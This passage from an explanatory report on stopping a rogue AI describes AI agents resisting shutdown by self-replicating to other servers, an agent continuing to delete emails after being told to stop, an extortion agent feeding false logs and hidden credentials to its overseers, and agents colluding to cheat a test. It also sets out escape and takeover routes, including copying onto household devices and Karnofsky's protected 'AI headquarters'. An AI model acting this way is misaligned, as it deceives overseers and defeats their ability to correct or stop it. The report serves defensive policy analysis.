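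Defenders usually have more time to deal with training data than with stolen credentials, because the data has no effect until the developer starts a new training run, and the developer decides when that is. OpenAI now plans stricter filtering of model-written data for this stage of training. A developer that records which model wrote each batch of data can also withdraw everything a rogue model produced before using it again. That only works for data in the developer's own collection. Other developers can also collect text that an agent has posted on the public web, and they may not know where it came from.

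## Agents, people and machines that carry on without the main model

A leftover script can only do the task it was written to do. An AI could also leave behind delegates that can notice a change and decide how to respond, such as other AI agents, people and some machines. What they do after the main facility shuts down depends on whether they were waiting for instructions, what keeps them supplied, and who can stop them.

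| Delegate | Needs further instructions? | What keeps it supplied | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using another company's model | No, if its files contain its goal | A model account and a cheap server | The model's provider or the server's host |
| Agent running an open-weight model | No, if its files contain its goal | Chips and power | Whoever controls the machine |
| Hired worker | Yes, after the current job | Pay | The worker, the hiring platform or the police |
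| Committed supporter | No | The supporter's own income | The supporter or the police |
| Machine controlled over a link | Yes | Power, upkeep and the link | Whoever can cut the link |
| Machine with onboard control | Not until its task ends | Battery or fuel, and upkeep | Whoever can reach it |

### Agents that run on somebody else's model

OpenClaw is free software that turns a language model into an agent with access to its owner's files, email, calendar and online accounts. It became popular in early 2026, and by May, five months after its first code appeared, it had over 360,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The software contains no model. Its owner usually gives it a key to an account with a model provider, and the agent sends its requests to that provider.

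A few text files make one OpenClaw agent different from another. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that each agent starts every session by reading SOUL.md, which describes its personality, values and way of communicating. Other files hold its memory.

Such an agent can therefore multiply without anyone copying any weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, describes agents that copy their text files to another server and start a new agent from them. The files total about 50 kilobytes, so a connection that takes 22 hours to send a 1 TB model would send them in about four milliseconds. A cap on outgoing traffic that protects weights would not stop the agent from copying itself.

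In the essay's harmless example, an owner tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server and wakes up to two agents with the same personality. The copy becomes a problem when nobody is watching it. The idea predates OpenClaw. The RepliBench tests, which Black, Stickland and colleagues built for UK AISI in 2025, already covered agents that use a model without having their own copy of it.

Suppose a rogue AI writes its aims and notes into such files and uses them to start agents on another company's model. Destroying the AI's own data center would not interrupt these agents. However, they would be only as capable as that model, and they would have to pay to use it.

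An AI agent can keep working after its model is replaced. An agent called Luna manages Andon Market, an experimental shop that the company Andon Labs runs in San Francisco, and was already managing staff there in August 2026. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December a tablet on the counter listed Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic had released that model only in November, so Luna had changed models since August but kept its name and job.

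### Goals that spread between agents

An AI might also pass its aims to agents it did not create. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted tens of thousands of them in early 2026, but it is poor evidence of what agents do by themselves. People faked some posts and heavily prompted others, and nobody could tell how many. The site lost nearly all its momentum within a couple of months.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility under controlled conditions in *Mind Viruses*, using agents modeled on OpenClaw. They gave one agent a goal and instructions to spread it, then let it exchange messages with a second agent. They wiped the second agent's conversation before introducing it to a third, so the goal could carry over only if the second agent had saved it in its own files. The chain continued for up to ten steps.

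Some goals reached the end of the chain mostly intact. The first agent had no part in the later steps, so switching it off would not have stopped them. As with copies of a model, a goal keeps spreading as long as each agent passes it to more than one other on average. If agents convince 20 percent of those they meet, each would have to meet more than five on average.

Other goals changed as they spread. A message about American dominance turned into one about the stability of the agents' Linux computers. A goal could keep spreading just as well after its original content had faded. This makes it harder for an AI to get its plans carried out, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone else.

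Harmful goals spread less readily than harmless ones. In a separate test with a team of six coding agents, a goal of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or either of two Claude models. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. That seems fair, but every owner would have to add the warning, and many OpenClaw owners probably wouldn't hear that they should.

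### How much model providers can do

An agent that relies on a model run by another company stops working when that company refuses its requests. In the discussion under *Personality Self-Replicators*, the essay's author put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 at below 20 percent. The main reason was that open-weight models were still bad at long tasks, so the agents would depend on a few companies that could cut them off. Hosting companies can also shut down an agent's server, and payment companies can block its cards, but cryptocurrency is harder to block.

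OpenAI has already suppressed something similar. In 2025, users of its GPT-4o model began sharing prompts that produced "awakened" personas, which talked about their own consciousness and encouraged people to spread them. OpenAI trained its models not to support these personas, sent suspicious conversations to a different model, and eventually withdrew GPT-4o from its chat service despite protests. The wave of personas ended, although the prompts are still online.

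This worked because OpenAI controlled the weights and the computers, was willing to act, and had no competitor offering to host the personas. An experiment from April 2026 removed some of those advantages. Researchers took one of the personas from Reddit, gave it Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an assistant, and let it specify training data for successors on an ordinary copy of GPT-4o and on the open-weight model Llama 3.3. The original persona was then shown pairs of answers, one its own and one from a successor, and asked to pick its own. It was right 29 times out of 50 against the GPT-4o successor and 26 times against the Llama successor, little better than guessing.

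The written prompt may account for most of the successor's resemblance to the original. Without it, the original distinguished the GPT-4o successor from itself 49 times out of 50. With it, the original misidentified even an untrained GPT-4o's answers as its own 39 times out of 50. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o but not Llama.

Providers' control also weakens as smaller models improve. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could copy themselves onto cheap household devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the whole process in a simplified test, and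 Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match it by the end of 2026.

An agent of this kind carries its own model, so no provider can cut it off. It would spread slowly, doubling over days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month. It would be far less capable than the AI that launched it, and a TV box is poorly suited to running a long, complicated plan.

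This evidence supports relying on providers, but only for a limited time. In late 2026 they can still cut off the most capable delegates, because those need the best models. They are already losing the ability to cut off less capable ones, and the author's reason for optimism in March looked weaker by October.

Providers also have to know which customers to cut off, and a strike might destroy the records that identify them. Blocking most of the agents but not all of them could also make matters worse. One reader of the essay compared this to an unfinished course of antibiotics, since the agents that remain are the hardest to block and can then multiply.

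Sometimes the owner is the only person who can act in time. In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) describes how Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk and continue after she told it to stop. She had to shut it down, which worked because she was watching and knew where the agent was running.

### People who work for an AI

AI agents already hire people. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents advertise jobs in the physical world. Semafor reports that one agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid somebody to bring more. The startup investor Y Combinator lists an AI-managed laundromat among the company's projects. A legal paper, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), argues that an AI agent gains every physical ability a person has by hiring people, including driving, moving objects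 and meeting others face to face.

The market was small at first. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 listings on RentAHuman on February 20. At least 99 had come through connections meant for software, though a person may have been behind any of them. The listings offered 12,049 places at a median of $25 per worker, but workers had filled only about 300. A reporter who looked for work there for two days earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). More physical work was available by the end of May. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found that 48.5 percent of 779 task listings, nearly all on RentAHuman, called for action in the physical world.

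Hired workers would probably be the first to stop if the AI stopped responding. They would finish their current job, wait for a reply and move on when no money came. RentAHuman holds the payment until a job is complete, and many jobs require proof such as a photograph, which a person or program has to check. But workers might well not connect the lack of a reply with a bombed data center. The site labeled all 99 jobs posted by software as coming from humans, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether an AI was employing them.

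Ordinary employees are less dependent on the AI. Luna advertised, interviewed for and filled two full-time jobs at Andon Market, but Fortune (2026) reports that the workers are formally employed by Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissing one of them, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. If Luna vanished, the shop could presumably open the next morning. The same independence would be a problem if the company were a front for a rogue AI, because its staff might keep the servers running and the rent paid for as long as there was money in the bank, without ever knowing whom they worked for.

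People can stay deceived after the AI that deceived them is gone. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight and, in one short exchange, got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. In the cyber firm's case, the victims believed they were paying consulting fees. Any who had set up a regular payment would keep paying until an accountant questioned it.

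Someone acting under threat from the AI wouldn't know the threat had gone, so they might keep obeying for a while, but they would have less reason to with each week that passed without hearing from it. There is little evidence on this. Krueger recalls that Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar in 2023 that it could blackmail and ruin him, but few people worried, because it had no means of doing so.

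Committed supporters are the most troublesome group because they may try to bring the AI back when it goes silent. When OpenAI suppressed certain GPT-4o personas, some people who had formed intense relationships with them tried, unpaid, to move them to other models, though they mostly failed to get the same character back. A supporter who held a copy of a rogue AI's weights, or just its text files and passwords, could restart it. A criminal partner might do the same for profit, or take over the scheme without the AI.

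### Robots, drones and orders already placed

A machine that depends on a remote model stops being useful when that model shuts down. Moxie, an $800 robot companion for children, used a language model in the cloud to hold conversations. When its maker, Embodied, ran out of money in December 2024, it warned owners that the robots would stop working. It later released software that let owners run a replacement server. So a machine like this may be able to work with a different model, which an AI's surviving agents could perhaps provide.

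Many machines combine onboard and remote control. Waymo's driverless taxis are driven by computers in the car, which sometimes send questions to remote staff. In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but so many requested confirmation that the staff fell behind, and some cars sat blocking intersections.

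Military drones often continue their missions after losing their radio link, while most consumer drones fly home or land. Iranian-designed Shahed drones can fly to coordinates entered before launch without further instructions. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones hidden in trucks. Pilots flew them remotely, but the service said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route.

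Destroying a data center would not stop drones like these once they were in the air, but they don't stay up for long. A small quadcopter flies for perhaps half an hour, and even a 2,000-kilometer flight takes a Shahed only about eleven hours. After that, somebody has to prepare and launch more.

Robots on the ground also need power and repairs. In June 2025, Google DeepMind released a robot-control model that runs entirely on the robot, so the robot can keep working without a network until its battery runs out, usually within a few hours. Some humanoid robots can now change their own batteries, but none is known to be able to keep a group of robots in repair without people. NASA's Curiosity rover has operated on Mars for more than a decade without anyone touching it, but it cost about $2.5 billion and still gets its instructions from Earth.

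Factories can run unattended for longer. At the Japanese company Fanuc, robots have long built other robots for up to 30 days without supervision. People still bring the parts, take away the finished robots and fix what breaks. An automated laboratory can also finish the experiments in its queue, but then it runs out of supplies.

Gruetzemacher suggests building a check into the hardware of autonomous systems so that they work only with valid cryptographic authorization. If people had to renew that authorization every day, for example, a robot fleet would stop within a day of their refusing to renew it, whatever its onboard software did. The check has to be installed before the emergency, and an army would probably not want it in drones built to keep flying without contact.

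Once a supplier has the AI's order and the money, its staff will make and ship the goods as part of their normal work, even if the data center has been destroyed. An order that needs another payment or an answer to a question will probably stall. To stop the other orders, someone would have to find the suppliers before they deliver, and the AI's payment records may be the only list of them.

Something that reproduces by itself is the clear exception to all these limits. If an AI had arranged the release of a dangerous pathogen, the outbreak would need no instructions, electricity or spare parts, and destroying every computer on Earth would not end it.

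### Karnofsky's protected sites

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could combine many of these delegates into something much harder to shut down. He was answering the objection that people could simply unplug AIs that turned against them.

He deliberately assumed AIs that were no smarter than people but were determined to work together against humanity. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first such AI could then run several hundred million copies for a year. He accepted that if their hostility became obvious, people could drastically reduce the AIs' numbers by attacking the few places that held most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need what he called an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers, build equipment and make plans.

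Karnofsky saw several ways for AIs to get a site. Human allies, recruited through money, deception, threats or sincere promises, could buy the property and rent the servers in their own names. The AIs could hide inside a company while appearing to work hard for it. If they already operated military drones, they might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government. The site would then grow, its real purpose still unclear, until it had enough weapons and allies that people hesitated to attack it.

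The evidence from 2026 supports the early steps better than the later ones. AI agents can recruit people cheaply, and those people may not know what they are working for. Agents can also cooperate in large numbers without permission, as about 1,200 did on OpenAI's improvised message board. But they did it to cheat on a test, and OpenAI shut them down within weeks. METR found that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, which counts against the plan to hide inside a company, at least as of early 2026.

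Size is a bigger problem than Karnofsky allowed. He thought a huge population of AIs might fit into a relatively small space, perhaps underground. An eight-GPU server that handles a dozen tasks at once with the 1 TB model draws about 11 kilowatts, so a million agents would need some 83,000 servers and over 900 megawatts, which is about the output of a nuclear reactor and too much to hide. Ten thousand agents would need around 830 servers and 9 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data center. Those 830 servers would cost at least $330 million. An AI that earned nothing in four days of trying is far from being able to buy them, but it might steal the money. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

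There is almost no evidence yet that AIs could defend a site by force. The drones and robots that would guard it still need people to supply and repair them, and its chips and power supply would also need people to maintain them over the years. For now, a rogue AI's best protection would be to lease a site in somebody else's name, which would work only until an investigator connected the tenant to the AI.

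A government could offer much stronger protection. If it found a capable rogue AI on its territory, it might prefer to keep and use the AI, believing it could keep the AI under control. Other countries might then know where the AI was but be unable to destroy it without starting a war.

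## Cutting off facilities, power and networks in one country

A government that finds a rogue AI on its own territory has less destructive options than a missile strike. Colgan and colleagues arrange these options in six steps. Officials start with the most precise and move to the next step when one fails.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the AI and detect trouble | Developer, or the firm that deploys the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
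| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses or does not answer, or the AI has compromised it |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Companies that carry its traffic, internet exchanges, the building's operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
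| 6. Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The first three steps already ran into problems in 2026. OpenAI's agents used credentials that the company didn't know they had, and when it shut down the research model in July, it missed one version for four days. Axios reports that OpenAI now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would save the time people spend deciding, but they would still stop only the copies on hardware that OpenAI controls.

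### An agent on leased machines

Colgan and colleagues built the cyber firm's case so that the lower steps fail one after another. Monitoring fails because the agent sends the firm false logs. Revoking credentials fails because the agent has created more of them under the firm's verified billing account. Shutting down the model fails because the developer licensed its weights to the firm to run privately, on terms that restrict what the firm may build and sell but give the developer no control over the finished agent or its machines. If the firm had used the model over the internet, as most customers do, the developer could have closed the firm's account.

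The remaining option is to act at the building itself. The agent runs in a colocation data center, where many companies keep or rent machines under one roof, and the staff could disconnect the right machines in minutes. It is less certain that they would, because the customer pays its bills, nothing looks wrong in its logs, and the complaint comes from strangers. A call from the FBI might persuade many operators, but officials would need a court order to compel one that refused.

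They could also cut the building's network connections from outside. A complete cut would separate the agent from its victims and leave its logs intact for investigators. But cables from several companies may enter the building, and the agent could continue over a mobile phone connection if somebody had set one up. The legal basis is also uncertain. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or a threat of war, but no president has ever used it against the internet.

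Cutting grid power becomes relevant only after all this. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why a shutdown might reach that stage: the developer won't act, it can't act, the AI has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that the AI is out of control. All four are very unlikely to happen together by chance, but they argue that a capable AI could bring them about by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people who would order the shutdown.

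An AI good enough at deception to get past the developer and the firm could probably also move to other machines, and Colgan and colleagues do not expect a power cut to stop an AI that moves faster than people can find it. So the power cut is useful only against a fairly narrow range of AIs, those that can deceive both companies but can't leave the machines they are on. The cyber firm's agent might be in that range if its model is so large that it needs eight suitable GPUs, since few of the organizations it has broken into would own that many. It would not be in that range if the model fitted on one chip.

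### From one chip to a whole site

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options for shutting down an AI by level, from chips and buildings through networks to software. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical ability to carry out a shutdown but may have had no part in developing the AI. The actions at each level range from narrow to broad, such as blocking a single network address or cutting the connections between a great many, and disconnecting one chip or an entire data center.

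How precisely people can cut power depends on where they cut it, though the ladder can make it look like the crudest option in every case. Many operators can remotely switch off individual outlets in a rack, which is about as precise as stopping a machine gets, but a utility cutting power at a substation can't tell one tenant's servers from another's.

The right measure also depends on the threat. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model through an ordinary account, Feldgoise and colleagues think it may be enough to block the criminal's address, restrict the account or disconnect some chips. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may call for several broader measures at once, and the organizations that control them would have to coordinate. Somebody first has to work out where the activity is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls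 that measure, how to reach them, and how to check afterward that it worked. In the cyber firm's case, a working phone number for the night shift at the right data center might help more than a new law.

All these options assume that the AI is in a data center. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) call shutting down such an AI relatively straightforward technically. They think it is unclear whether shutting down an AI that has spread to personal computers is feasible, and even finding it could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". The three work at Soares's institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how easy it is to switch off a data center.

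Their ratings of the tools show the same divide. They see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers, or restricting chips at the data center level. They give their lowest rating, meaning that no working prototype exists, to chips that report their own location and to restrictions on consumer computers. Defenders are therefore best equipped to deal with an AI that is still running where its operator installed it.

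### Batteries, generators and fuel

Cutting the power is "technically straightforward" for people inside the building. Many data centers have an emergency power-off button, meant mainly for fires, that disconnects the servers from the batteries and generators as well as from the grid. A utility can cut off only the grid power, and data centers spend a great deal of money to keep running without it.

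The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes data centers' backup power equipment in its January 2025 *Incident Review*. When the grid voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) instantly supplies power from batteries. Some buildings have large UPS units that each support 2 to 5 megawatts (MW), and others have a small one of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each rack. The batteries usually last only minutes, which is long enough to start a diesel generator. Another design replaces the batteries with a heavy spinning flywheel, which keeps the power flowing while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

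After that, the limit is fuel. Operators commonly store enough for a day or two and arrange deliveries for longer outages. Gottlieb, in *Data Centers and Outages*, reports that data centers in two northern Virginia counties each need 30 to 60 MW. At roughly 270 liters of diesel per megawatt-hour, a 30 MW building burns about 190,000 liters a day, or five to six tanker trucks. If police stopped the trucks, the building could still run until its tanks were empty, and Palisade's agents needed less than three hours to copy themselves to three more countries.

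An operator who wanted to keep the AI running could also switch off everything else to save fuel. Two days of fuel for the whole building contains enough energy, in principle, to run one eight-GPU server for nearly 15 years. It would run out sooner because large generators waste fuel at low loads and diesel goes bad in storage, but waiting for the tanks to empty would still be a poor way to stop an uncooperative operator.

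### When Virginia's data centers left the grid

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and several accidents there have shown how well the backup works.

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a piece of lightning protection failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many data centers have a control that switches the building to backup power after three such dips within a minute, and the building stays on backup power until a person reconnects it. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, and NERC found that about 1,260 MW of it did not return for hours. No utility equipment had disconnected any of these customers. Blunt and Hiller (2026) report in *A New Threat to Power Grids* that about 70 data centers dropped off the grid that evening, and that about 40 did so in February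 2025.

A much larger event followed on July 22, 2026. According to preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a wire pulled loose from its fitting on a line in Ashburn at 7:56 a.m., and data centers using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which made a second group switch too. In all, around 3,800 MW of demand left the grid, more than the output of three large nuclear reactors. The owners moved it back within 30 minutes.

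POWER Magazine says that, from inside the building, a switch of this kind is "a clean success". An AI in one of those buildings would most likely have kept running.

These episodes were short, and the data centers could have gone back to the grid at any time. A fire at a Loudoun County substation in the summer of 2025 was closer to a forced disconnection. Gottlieb, citing Virginia's environmental regulator, reports that the data centers served by the substation ran on backup power for several days. He adds that some owners are looking at ways to keep running for up to six months without the grid.

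The July event also gives some idea of how a deliberate cut would affect everyone else on the grid. A sudden drop in demand raises the grid's frequency and voltage, which can damage equipment. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, reports that it restored the balance between supply and demand in nine minutes with no serious effect on reliability. So cutting off one campus should be safe. Northern Virginia's two main data center clusters have a combined peak demand of over 6,400 MW, so cutting off all of the region's data centers would be riskier, and a careful operator would do it in stages.

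Regulators are now writing rules in response to these events. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in November. The proposals are meant to keep the grid stable, and are expected to lead in 2027 to a requirement that data centers stay connected through brief disturbances. A register proposed in NERC's draft may be more useful for stopping an AI. It would list the owners and operators of computing sites of 50 MW or more that connect to high-voltage lines, so officials would at least know whom to call. It would not list the firms that rent machines at those sites.

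### Campuses with their own power plants

Some new data centers barely use the grid. Developers got tired of waiting years for a connection and started building gas turbines, generators and fuel cells on site. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* cites one research firm that lists 59 data centers, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts (GW), that plan to build some power of their own. It also cites another that tracks 12 projects, with 10.6 GW of announced capacity, that would rely mainly on on-site power. The energy investor Jigar Shah predicts that much of this won't get built.

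The utility supplies little or no power that it could cut off at a site of that kind, but most of the turbines need a gas pipeline. Gas is hard to store in bulk, so closing a valve on the pipeline would stop them fairly soon. The site would then switch to its backup diesel generators, as a small off-grid data center in Virginia did in the summer of 2026 when its turbines failed for 24 hours.

These sites have also been less reliable so far. One in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of trouble with its power and cooling equipment, according to Axios. Cooling is a weak point in any data center, since densely packed AI chips overheat and shut down within minutes of losing it. But the cooling equipment usually runs on the same backup power, so somebody has to get into the building to switch the cooling off.

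### Who can order the power off

Colgan and colleagues write that if an AI had to be stopped tomorrow by cutting its power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules were not designed for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for a computing facility that could harm people thousands of miles away.

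Part of the difficulty in cutting off power is that federal and state governments divide authority over electricity. A data center buys electricity as a retail customer, and Law360's *DOE's Data Center Proposal May Spark Grid Policy Turf War* (2025) describes a decades-old view that only the states may regulate retail sales. The federal government has challenged that view, but its aim was to get data centers onto the grid faster.

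Its best-known emergency power, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, has the same bias toward connection. It lets the Energy Department order temporary connections of power plants or transmission lines during a war or an emergency. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes how the department used it for the Campbell power plant in Michigan, although state and federal regulators had already decided that the region didn't need the plant. A president willing to stretch the law that far might also stretch it to disconnect a data center, and the lawsuit would come afterward.

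A 2015 amendment comes closer, allowing the energy secretary to order emergency measures to protect the grid once the president declares a grid security emergency, for example in response to a cyberattack. An agent that extorts money from hospitals wouldn't qualify. But the cyber firm's agent has also broken into utilities, so a government lawyer could probably argue that it qualifies.

Officials can take a data center off the grid when electricity is short. In *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, Combs (2026) reports on an October order that let a power distributor tell its largest customers to switch to their backup supplies. This is the nearest thing to a tested procedure, but it would not stop a rogue AI, because the backup supplies are meant to keep the computers running. In *Infrastructure Risk*, the AI Now Institute urges cities to include in their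 approvals a right to curb or temporarily shut off a data center's energy. The institute has heatwaves in mind, but such a clause might also prevent a dispute about who has authority in an AI emergency.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court. They do not estimate how long that would take. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, sometimes on the same day, and the order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. But first someone has to trace the agent to a building and gather enough evidence to convince the judge, while the firm that runs the agent sincerely insists that its logs show nothing wrong. Someone then has to deliver the order and make sure the operator obeys it. According to Heatmap News, the paper raises the concern that an agent could copy itself elsewhere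 in the meantime.

Police can also seize computers with a search warrant, which is a much more familiar procedure but not always a precise one. In 2011, FBI agents investigating one customer of a hosting company took racks of servers from a data center in Reston, Virginia, and knocked several unrelated websites offline.

Officials may also not want to act. In June 2026 the Justice Department intervened on the side of Elon Musk's xAI in a lawsuit over gas turbines at one of the company's data centers. DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, reports that the Defense Department called the site critical to national security and disclosed that the military had used xAI's Grok model to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war. The same officials would be unlikely to cut the site's power on a suspicion.

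These obstacles matter most in cases of moderate severity. Colgan and colleagues accept that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilization were threatened. An agent that extorts money from a few hundred organizations is serious enough to stop, but probably not enough for a utility executive to risk prison or bankruptcy. Current policy proposals, including kill-switch bills, would not solve this problem. Colgan and colleagues object that these proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

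### What destruction adds

A strike avoids most of these problems because it doesn't depend on whether the operator agrees, whether the AI has taken over the building's controls, or how much diesel is in the tanks.

Destruction also lasts longer than an ordinary shutdown. After a shutdown, an owner who is losing money or an official whom the AI has persuaded might turn the power back on, or the restraining order might expire. Nobody can restart a burned-out server, though the damage may be uneven, as it was at Amazon's sites.

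Within one country, police can get most of these benefits without explosives. Officers with a warrant can enter without the operator's consent and press the emergency power-off button. If they then remove the servers or guard the door, nobody can restart the AI there. They would probably arrive before anyone had approved an air strike. A government in control of its own territory therefore has little reason to destroy a data center unless armed people are defending it. The case for a strike is stronger when the data center is in another country whose government won't act, but the strike may then start a war.

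The police can also save the evidence. Ideally they would disconnect the network, then copy the machines' memory before cutting the power, because the memory may hold credentials or plans that the agent never stored on a drive. A bomb could destroy both the memory and the building's network records.

Destroying a data center could also kill people. A large one may have dozens of technicians, guards and cleaners on a shift, often with construction crews next door. Warning them in time might also warn the AI, if it can read the operator's messages. In a shared building, the other tenants, possibly including some of the hospitals that the agent was extorting, would lose their machines and any data they kept only there.

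## Measures with global reach: internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulse and AI against AI

A government that believed a rogue AI had already spread across many countries could not send police to guard every building where a copy might be running. It would want a measure that works even if no one knows where the AI is. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three candidates: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons, a shutdown of the global internet, and software built to fight the rogue AI.

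Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, that it can act in the physical world and keep running without human maintainers, and that officials have concluded it threatens an imminent catastrophe for people and for the US government. He considers only last-resort measures that might reach the whole world and that the United States could take alone and quickly, because there might be no time to negotiate with other countries. After a brief look, he leaves out strikes on data centers and other computing or power infrastructure because they would be hard to scale up worldwide.

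No AI is known to fit this description yet, since today's systems depend on people to make chips and run power grids. Measures that might be justified against such an AI would be far out of proportion to the threat from the cyber firm's extortion agent.

### A nuclear burst at high altitude

A nuclear weapon that explodes near the edge of space produces an electromagnetic pulse that reaches the ground over a huge area. The pulse has three components. E1 is extremely fast and intense, E2 resembles the effects of lightning, and E3 is slower, lasts longer and can drive damaging currents through power lines.

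Vermeer concentrates on E1, which is the most dangerous to electronics because it creates high voltages in anything that conducts. The standard estimate of its peak strength is 50,000 volts per meter. At that strength a conductor 1 centimeter long picks up 500 volts, which could destroy a small component attached to it. Longer wires pick up more. Above a certain size, a bigger bomb doesn't make the field stronger.

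Buildings weaken the pulse. Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB), and every 20 dB cuts the field strength tenfold. A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 dB, so the field inside would drop to 5,000 volts per meter and the same short conductor would pick up 50 volts. Concrete and masonry provide less shielding, but still a significant amount. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would help them survive.

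Large data centers are often well shielded, while the grid consists largely of long wires in the open. An electromagnetic pulse could therefore black out a region but leave many of its servers running on backup generators.

Only setting off a real pulse could settle the question. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in space after 1962. In the best-known American test, Starfish Prime, an explosion 400 kilometers above the Pacific put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away. Modern computer chips, and data centers full of them, did not exist yet.

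### How many explosions it would take

A weapon generally has to explode less than 100 kilometers up to produce the peak field on the ground. The pulse can then cover more than a million square kilometers, but most of that area gets less than half the peak strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland, gets more than three-quarters of the peak.

From this, Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. For a tenth of the world's land, the calculation is

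150 million km² × 10% ÷ 100,000 km² per explosion = 150 explosions.

That assumes somebody knows which tenth to choose. Covering all of it would take about 1,500 warheads, which is most of what the United States has deployed. The explosions also couldn't all happen at once, because each one ionizes the atmosphere, which has to recover before the next can produce a full pulse. Vermeer does not know how long that takes.

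He argues that the option would be viable only if four assumptions held:

- the pulse damages or disrupts enough of the electronics it reaches;
- enough suitable weapons are available, with the means to deliver them to the right places;
- the attack does more harm to the AI's plans than to people's efforts to survive;
- no nuclear power is likely to retaliate on a massive scale.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the effect had to be global. The third depends on what the AI has left afterward. If it has shielded robots or can restore itself from backups, people will have wrecked the computers, telephones and power grids they need to fight it. A dormant copy on an unplugged drive would have a good chance of surviving.

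Retaliation may be the biggest problem. Vermeer writes that without prior communication, the attack would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike, and even partner countries might respond. Explaining the attack to Moscow and Beijing beforehand and convincing them would take time and give up much of the advantage of acting alone. If the defenders know where the AI is running, Vermeer would prefer that they cut the power to that cluster or region.

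Gruetzemacher allows for a pulse in one extreme situation, where the loss of control has gone so far that nobody can reach the people who operate the power stations and networks, or get them to act. A pulse, or the direct use of nuclear weapons, might then force a shutdown. He puts this in his most severe class of measures, which would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

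### Routing, names and cables

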